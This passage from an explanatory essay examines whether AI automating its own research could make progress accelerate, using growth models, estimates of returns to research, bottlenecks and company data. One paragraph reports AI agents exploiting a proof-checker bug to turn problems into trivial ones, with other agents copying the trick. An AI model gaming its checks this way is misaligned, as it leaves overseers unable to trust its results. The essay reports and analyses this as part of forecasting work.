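The exponent λ (lambda) represents duplication and is at most 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work and all of them have to coordinate.

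The exponent β (beta) represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts its percentage growth rate by 29%.

With a fixed number of researchers, *r* is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so a fixed staff cannot sustain even steady exponential growth. An industry can sustain it by hiring, but with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, it needs 64% more researchers each time *A* doubles, since 2^(0.5 ÷ 0.7) is about 1.64.

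### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the compute available to run it, *C*, multiplied by its efficiency:

L = C·A

If someone doubles the efficiency of the software, the same chips do twice as much research. Putting *C·A* in place of *L* in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* is constant, this has the same form as the original growth equation, with

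r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β. This can happen even if the laboratory adds no chips or staff, because each improvement in the software increases the labour available for the next.

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the supply of research labour, but steady growth requires only 64% more, so growth speeds up. If β is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.8, and steady growth requires 144% more labour for each doubling, so growth slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth slows only when β is larger than λ.

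This derivation assumes that AI can do every research task, which would be true of a system that could do all human intellectual work. If people still had to do some of the tasks, doubling *A* would not double total research labour. The derivation also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

### More labour or more intelligence

Because *A* measures efficiency, the model describes growth in AI labour, and Ord suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". The laboratory ends up with vastly more artificial researchers, each no cleverer than the first.

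Ord treats this as something like a lower bound. AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better use of their time. He adds that researchers still have to model an actual intelligence explosion. They have avoided it partly because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence, whereas compute per task is easy to count.

He also shows that the equation overstates how easily growth becomes singular. With dA/dt = k·A^r, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date, which follows from using a power of *A*. Suppose instead that each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows, so that the rate of progress is proportional to *A* times its logarithm. Growth is then still faster than exponential, but *A* stays finite at every date.

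For example, an AI capability might grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the capability grows enormously but never becomes infinite, though someone who knew only the standard equation would expect it to. Singular growth also requires the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, to shrink towards zero. So even good evidence that progress is accelerating would not be evidence of singular growth.

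### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the record of human research to estimate how many times software doubles in quality when the total research effort doubles. It uses this record because nobody can directly measure how AI would progress without human researchers while people still do much of the research.

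Eth and Davidson also use the letter *r* for this number, but it differs from the exponent in the growth equation, so "return to research" is a clearer name. In terms of Jones's equation, the return to research is λ ÷ β, so it is above 1 exactly when the exponent is. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the return to research is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2.

Suppose an AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled efficiency, so the same hardware can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

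If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come even faster. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months of the start. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to a return to research of 1.

For actual returns, Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7% a year, which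 suggests a return of about 4, though they advise treating this figure with particular caution.

They then adjusted the estimates for AI. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, might double the return. New capabilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, might double it again. Their best guess was then between 1 and 4. But all the data came from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress may have come from larger experiments. For a world with fixed hardware, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2.

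That range includes both outcomes. Eth and Davidson concluded that an intelligence explosion from software alone was "at least decently likely", but that nobody could be confident either way. They thought that if it happened, AI software might soon double every few days, compared with every few months in 2025.

The upper part of their range depends heavily on the two upward adjustments, which are judgements, not measurements. The image recognition data also concern how efficiently models can be trained, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently models run. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think experts disagree mainly because they lack strong evidence. They write that earlier estimates used flawed data and flawed models, including Jones's.

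Progress could still be dangerously fast if the return were slightly below 1. Suppose that software first doubles in one month and the return is 0.7. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would improve about thirtyfold in less than a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the yearly progress of leading AI in 2025, including gains from better and more numerous chips. With a return of 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the fifth would take less than five days.

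### When several loops feed one another

Eth and Davidson held hardware constant to isolate the effect of better software. In practice, AI could also help design chips, and companies could spend their earnings from AI on more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which several fields of research make one another more productive.

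Software and chips can accelerate together even if neither would alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.8%. Exponential growth requires the speed to rise by the full 1%, so software's percentage growth rate would fall if only software improved. Suppose that the same is true of chips, but that a 1% improvement in either field also raises the speed of progress in the other by 0.3%. If both fields improve by 1%, the speed of each rises by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%, so both growth rates increase.

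Davidson and colleagues derived the general condition for any number of fields. They combined these technological loops with an economic one, in which higher output pays for further research. Growth accelerates if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, which assumed that AI did all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, growth became singular within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

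The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to develop a system that can do that research. But it suggests that if we consider software alone, we could miss an acceleration that also involves chips and money.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration: about 50% for software alone, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements that accompany a qualitative argument. The two loops with the better odds also depend on factories, so they would probably be slower.

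The same calculation applies to laboratories that learn from one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that a group of laboratories can amplify its own progress even if no member could do so alone, because one laboratory's improvement becomes another's research tool. A regulator who examined each laboratory separately could therefore miss a self-sustaining loop across the group.

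Formal models can make weak inputs look better than they are. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related forecast by Davidson and Houlden, complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees. The reader thought crude estimates could be useful as long as their authors stressed how crude they were.

### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

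The models so far describe a future in which AI does all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop was already strong enough while people still did part of the work.

In this model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research improves algorithms. Each of these three links has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and progress becomes self-sustaining when this product exceeds 1.

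To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models' results on many benchmarks onto a single scale. One point is a small step, such as the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, and so do the number of researchers and the compute for experiments. In logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into steady growth, the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
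2. **Response of capability.** A model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of its training compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.
3. **Gain needed from each point.** For the product to exceed 1, each ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15%.
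4. **Gain so far.** Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, this is ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point.

The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half of the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. To reach 1, 16 points would have had to multiply research productivity by almost 12 instead of 4.

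With a return to research of 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to double research productivity, or growth slows. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If each point raised productivity by 15%, compounded, that would be just enough to double it. At 9% per point, productivity rises by only about 48%.

AI has nevertheless advanced very fast. This is consistent with the calculation, because companies have tripled their researchers and chips year after year, which can produce rapid progress without a self-sustaining loop. In Burtsev's model, too, more money or compute can speed up research without changing whether improvements amplify themselves. A steep benchmark curve is therefore poor evidence that the loop has passed the threshold for self-amplification. A loop that has just passed it may also look like ordinary progress at first.

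### How far to trust the inputs

The return to research of 1 is one rough growth rate divided by another. The figure for algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining. Two later estimates that also cover the rest of development are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The figure for researchers comes from companies' total staff, which includes people who do no research, and the figure for experimental compute comes from the growth in all AI chips.

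Cunningham and colleagues also leave out the compute that companies spend on running AI as a research assistant. They had no data on this share of spending, which is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing more than threefold a year but efficiency is not, the return to research is below 1.

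The response of 6.5 depends on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. But one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the gains may therefore appear only when developers also add compute, in which case 6.5 would be too high for a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips.

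The 9% is the least reliable number, because it rests on what engineers said about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Engineers' work is only part of research, so even a true fourfold gain there would raise total research output by less. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points don't measure exactly the same change.

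The result is sensitive to these inputs. In the table below, each row after the first changes one of them and leaves the rest as Cunningham and colleagues set them:

| Changed input | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| AI has doubled productivity, not quadrupled it | 1.0 | 15% | 0.28 |
| Research effort doubles each year instead of tripling | 1.6 | 10% | 0.89 |
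| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

A twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, and a yearly doubling is the low end of the estimates of staff growth. In the last row, the loop passes the threshold, even though the gain per point is still 9%. This doesn't make acceleration likely, because research effort may also have grown faster in the years when efficiency grew tenfold. If both grew tenfold, the return would be 1 again. But switching between two published estimates of algorithmic progress reverses the conclusion, so the calculation can't rule out that self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

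Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the gain per point, which provides a check on the 9%. They multiply the value of one ECI point, measured as the equivalent percentage increase in copies of the AI, by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Older studies suggest that a point is worth roughly as much as 15% to 30% more copies. For a 9% gain in research effort, running AI would have to account for between 29% and 58% of research spending. They think the real share is still low. Either the fourfold gain is exaggerated, as they suspect, or a point is worth more in today's models than the older studies suggest.

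However, the calibration leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which the money AI earns funds further AI development. Including this loop would raise the total.

### Why the gain per point may rise

The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. If each of the first eight points raised it by 3%, each of the last eight must have raised it by about 14%, almost the required rate, to produce a fourfold gain over all 16. The current figure could therefore be close to the threshold even though the average is well below it.

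Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase as AI becomes more capable. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to researchers. A small improvement matters more once AI does a large part of the work.

The division of spending has a similar effect. When companies spend more of their research budget on running AI, a better model improves more of the total effort. Under the older estimates of what a point is worth, AI labour would have to make up at least half of all research spending for each point to bring the required 15%. Under the lower estimate, even a laboratory that spent its entire budget on AI labour would fall just short of 15%.

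A company could also strengthen the loop without a more capable model. In Burtsev's version of the threshold, the loop's strength depends partly on how much of AI's potential contribution passes testing and is used in the next model. Suppose that the potential contribution is one and a half times what is needed to offset the rising difficulty. If half of it is used, the strength of the loop is 0.75. If better testing and faster review raise the share to 80%, the strength becomes 1.2, and improvements begin to amplify one another. Burtsev uses his scenarios to illustrate how such a loop would behave and does not estimate whether real laboratories have reached this point.

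Companies already hold much of the information that would improve these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

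## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

Even if AI progress starts to accelerate by itself, it may not keep accelerating. Better AI supplies more thinking, but research also needs compute, data, time and ways to tell a good result from a bad one. If any of these runs short, each improvement in AI adds less to the next one.

### Compute for experiments

Two inputs are complements if more of one helps little without more of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Suppose a laboratory has the compute for 100 experiments a month and just enough staff to analyse them. If it doubles its staff but the new staff can only analyse experiments, the laboratory learns nothing more, so staff and compute are complements. If the new staff can work out in advance which 50 experiments are worth running, the laboratory learns as much with half the compute, so staff and compute are substitutes.

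Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If research compute *K* and labour *L* have equal weight, the standard formula for research effort is

effort = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of *K* times *L*, and at σ = 0 it becomes the smaller of the two. The table shows what happens to research effort when AI multiplies the labour and compute stays at 1:

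| Labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, adding labour alone cannot more than double research effort. If compute's weight were one tenth instead of one half, research effort could rise almost tenfold. So even if compute and labour are complements, research could speed up a great deal before a shortage of compute prevented further acceleration.

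Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the elasticity σ affects the conditions for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as in Jones's equation. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts for less. With λ at 0.7, β at 0.5 and equal weights, the growth exponent drops from 1.2 to 0.85, so progress slows down instead of speeding up. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

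Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute can replace labour, from how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can replace labour. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

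They then repeated the estimate using the number of experiments instead of the amount of compute. Because the largest models kept growing, an experiment of nearly that size needed more compute every year. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

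The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. For the estimate based on experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The estimate based on compute is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to imply complements.

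Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute, not a third of it.

A laboratory might avoid the bottleneck by learning from small experiments, but only if AI kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, the laboratory can run a thousand small tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion.

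### Algorithms that need more compute to pay off

Small-scale experiments can also mislead, because some algorithms show their full value only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components less than doubled efficiency. Even with published estimates for the changes they didn't test, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times for small models.

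Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend continues up to the compute that developers used in 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

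If an invention becomes more valuable as compute grows, efficiency appears to improve every year even when nobody has invented anything new. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of the same series of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Estimates of the return to research that rely on past efficiency gains may therefore be too high for a laboratory running the feedback loop on a fixed number of chips.

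Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple model in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. With compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute.

Real algorithms are unlikely to stop improving so abruptly. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, far smaller than the leading models of 2023, so their results are better evidence that scale matters than of how much it matters. They also left out reinforcement learning, which has since become a large part of training. A laboratory that stopped buying chips would still have an enormous number of them, so if its AI invented something as good as the transformer, the gain could be large and immediate.

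Researchers also disagree about where efficiency gains come from. Genewein and colleagues attribute them largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If they are right, AI that can find thousands of small improvements with few resources could keep the loop going. But the loop would depend on rare inventions if Gundlach and colleagues are right, and the small tests that a laboratory can run in large numbers may not reveal those inventions.

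### Data and grading

Models are growing faster than the supply of new text to train them on. Genewein and colleagues call the resulting shortage the "data wall" and cite an estimate that developers will reach it within this decade. The shortage could weaken the loop, because some apparent progress in algorithms may come from improvements in data. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of web text gives only a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for post-training, since AI could help design the training exercises.

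Models can also write training data for their successors. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why this alone doesn't produce better models. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If developers train a successor to match a very large sample of these answers, and it does so perfectly, it will also answer "yes" 70% of the time and be no better than the original.

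With smaller samples, the copies get worse. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, which is 42% in this example. If each generation learns only from *N* answers by the previous one, it loses an average of 1/*N* of the diversity. With 100 answers per generation, diversity falls to about 15% after 100 generations, and eventually only one answer remains.

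Outside data can correct errors even if its share of the training data shrinks towards zero, as long as the share doesn't shrink too fast. If the share is a half in the first generation, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the original model's errors gradually disappear. But if it is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, half of the original error remains for good. Both examples ignore the effects of small samples.

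The correction can come from an independent test instead of data that people wrote. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won. A model can write its own proofs if a separate program checks them, or speed up its own code if a clock measures the result. So the argument applies only to training that lacks such a test. Developers already use these tests for mathematics and programming, but work that is hard to grade, such as choosing a research question, is more of a problem. Ord suggests that current systems might plateau at such work even with unlimited compute.

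Even a formal test can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

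A self-improvement loop with a faulty test could select the systems that are best at exploiting the fault. Grading also gets harder once AI surpasses people, because people can no longer compare its answers with their own. AI can help write and mark new tests, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open problem to measure general ability beyond the human level. They think a shortage of good tests could seriously slow progress.

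### When AI can do only part of the research

AI will probably become good at different parts of research at different times, because some parts are easier to grade than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the compute that process uses, the total falls from 100 units to 75, and training becomes a third more efficient. Halving it again brings the total to 62.5 units, a 20% gain in efficiency, and the next halving brings a gain of 11%. The other process still uses 50 units, so efficiency can at most double.

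A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its natural limit. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. A laboratory could therefore measure a feedback loop strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration and find a year later that the loop had become too weak.

The acceleration can continue if AI takes over the remaining human work quickly enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In its model, better technology lets the same compute do more research and reduces the share of tasks that need people. The second effect matters because, as Thorstad argued, the work that doesn't speed up limits the overall pace. If people's share of the work falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum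 speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

A system that could do all human intellectual work would remove this limit, because no intellectual task would need a person. Growth spurts are therefore most likely before AI can do all of this work. A laboratory might improve rapidly for months with an AI that excels at optimising code, then slow down because the AI can't decide what to investigate next. Even with a system that could do all intellectual work, the laboratory would still have to wait for experiments, a delay the model leaves out.

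### How long each cycle takes

Even with enough compute and data, a laboratory needs time to design a better model, train it, test it and put it to work on the next one. The usual growth equation leaves out this generation time and treats progress as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce another.

Ord compares the feedback loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again, so the volume rises in steps. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and a continuous equation describes the result well enough. In AI development, a step can take months or years.

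If each cycle of self-improvement takes a fixed time, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however much it grows per cycle. Suppose each cycle takes six months and increases capability *A* by *A*². Starting from 1, *A* rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two and a half years. This is extremely fast, but only a limited number of cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If *A* instead grew continuously at a rate of *A*² per six months, it would become infinite after six months.

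For singular growth, the cycles have to get shorter. Ord proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so fast that an endless series of them adds up to a finite total.
- Capability rises above every limit if the cycles continue for ever.

He calls the requirement on generation times the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps. Solomonoff's example of computers that design faster computers meets both conditions. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and together they take four years. But shrinking isn't always enough. If the times are two years divided by one, by two, by three and so on, they also approach zero, yet their total grows without limit:

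| Cycles completed | Years if every cycle takes 2 years | Years if cycle *n* takes 2/*n* years | Years if each cycle takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5.9 | Just under 4 |
| 100 | 200 | 10.4 | Just under 4 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 15.0 | Just under 4 |

A small gain per cycle is enough if the generation times shrink fast enough. For example, *A* could increase by 1 each time, or by one half, then a third, then a quarter. No gain per cycle can make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

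However, ruling out singular growth is no reason to expect slow growth, because growth that isn't singular can be faster in practice. Two of Ord's examples show this if the first cycle takes a year. In one, cycle *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^A. *A* never becomes infinite, but starting from 1, it has more than 600 digits after about two years. In the other, cycle *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This growth is singular, but *A* takes about a century to become infinite, and after seven years it has only risen from 1 to about 8.2.

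Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the current technology for printing chips could take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. A model can redesign its own harness in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out soon. Ord therefore thinks that if growth becomes faster than exponential, it will most likely not be singular.

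Burtsev finds a related limit in a model with a fixed development cycle. If each improvement leads to 1.2 times as much improvement one six-month cycle later, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 44% a year, which is 20% compounded twice. More chips or researchers can bring a laboratory closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a stronger feedback loop can raise it.

### From acceleration to a plateau

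If generation times shrink and then reach a minimum, an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Ord describes a course that he finds plausible, in which each cycle improves AI by a constant percentage. The figures here are invented and assume a gain of 50% per cycle:

1. **Human-speed growth.** People do the research, and a cycle takes a year. AI improves by 50% a year.
2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work, and the cycles get shorter. At six months per cycle, AI improves 2.25-fold a year, and at three months about fivefold.
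3. **Faster exponential growth.** The cycles can't get any shorter than a month. AI improves about 130-fold a year, but this rate no longer rises.
4. **Plateau.** AI approaches some limit, the gain per cycle shrinks, and growth levels off.

Progress is faster than exponential only while the cycles of improvement are getting shorter. Most of the improvement could still come after they reach their minimum length, because growth is then at its fastest. If each cycle added a fixed amount of capability instead of multiplying it, growth after that point would be linear. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

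How capable AI is when progress plateaus depends on what causes the plateau. Discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that it continues until AI reaches the limits of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict every chaotic system or win a game from a hopeless position. But these limits may be far above anything that matters in practice. For example, Genewein and colleagues note that no computer can search every possible game of chess to play provably perfect moves, but programs can play extremely well without doing so.

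AI could reach the limits of its hardware well before the limits set by physics, because even the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows. As models grow, chips also spend more of their time moving data between memory and processors and from one chip to another. Each added chip then improves performance by less, unless engineers find a new design.

Algorithms have limits too, since even the best neural network might use compute less efficiently than some other kind of system. Burtsev models how the feedback loop could weaken as AI nears the limit of the current approach. Let *x* be the progress towards that limit, from 0 to 1, and let the difficulty of further research be 2 ÷ (1 − *x*). Suppose the gain from better AI stays at 4. The strength of the loop, which is the gain divided by the difficulty, starts at 2. Halfway to the limit, the difficulty has doubled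 to 4, the strength has fallen to 1, and improvements stop amplifying themselves. AI can still improve after that, and a scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away.

Missing data could cause a plateau even with excellent chips and algorithms, because much practical knowledge has never been written down. A deeper problem is that AI that learned mainly from human writing might be limited to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained only on scientific writing from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation.

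This is only a thought experiment, and it leaves out much of what an AI researcher could do. People before Newton couldn't have worked out general relativity by reading either. That took centuries of observation and new mathematics. AI systems could also make observations and invent concepts, but they would have to wait for chemical reactions and other physical processes, which would slow the loop.

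AI as a whole could become more capable even if individual systems reached a limit. Genewein and colleagues suggest that millions of copies working together might surpass human organisations even if each copy stayed near human level. This would work best for problems that the copies could divide up. Adding more copies might not help if they all lacked a concept needed to solve the problem.

### The "normal technology" view

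Even very rapid progress inside AI companies might change the rest of the world slowly, because useful products take time to develop and adopt, as they did with electricity. This is part of the "normal technology" view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Genewein and colleagues summarise this possibility as one in which AGI could have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies would have time to adapt.

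Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that supports the idea of a lag. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

The survey provides little evidence about the loop inside AI companies, which can use their own models for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. A government that relied on the lag in adoption would have time to adapt to the AI people were already using, but might not have time to prepare for the newer AI the companies had developed.

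Slow adoption could hold back the loop by reducing the money available for chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect that if progress continues to depend on more compute, even minor obstacles to using AI would slow the growth of revenue and therefore of compute. Public opposition can limit compute more directly. They cite a report that local resistance caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026. How much this would slow AI research depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

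## How to read the evidence from AI companies

Outsiders see only what AI companies choose to publish about their research. Anthropic has published the most, including the share of code that its Claude models write and how fast those models improve. Some of these figures are stronger evidence of the feedback loop than others. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its progress, and even a large speedup might not start a loop that keeps accelerating by itself.

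Many of the figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. Impressive figures may attract investors, but Anthropic also used these figures to argue that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, which investors may like less.

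### Code written by AI

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% is a cautious count because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports a later figure from a securities filing.

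Claude's share of the code shows that engineers now leave most of the writing to it, but doesn't measure how much time they save or how much the code matters. If Claude writes 1,000 lines where an engineer would have written 100, its share goes up even though the program does the same job.

The amount of code per engineer is slightly better evidence, because it measures a change in output. It stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic wrote that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

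The securities filing gave a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may count code differently. If they don't, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that the engineers' useful output did too. Lines of code become a worse measure as AI writes more of them, because extra lines take almost no human effort.

Some of the extra code also does jobs that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes, though useful, did not speed up the next model's development by four years.

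### What employees say about their productivity

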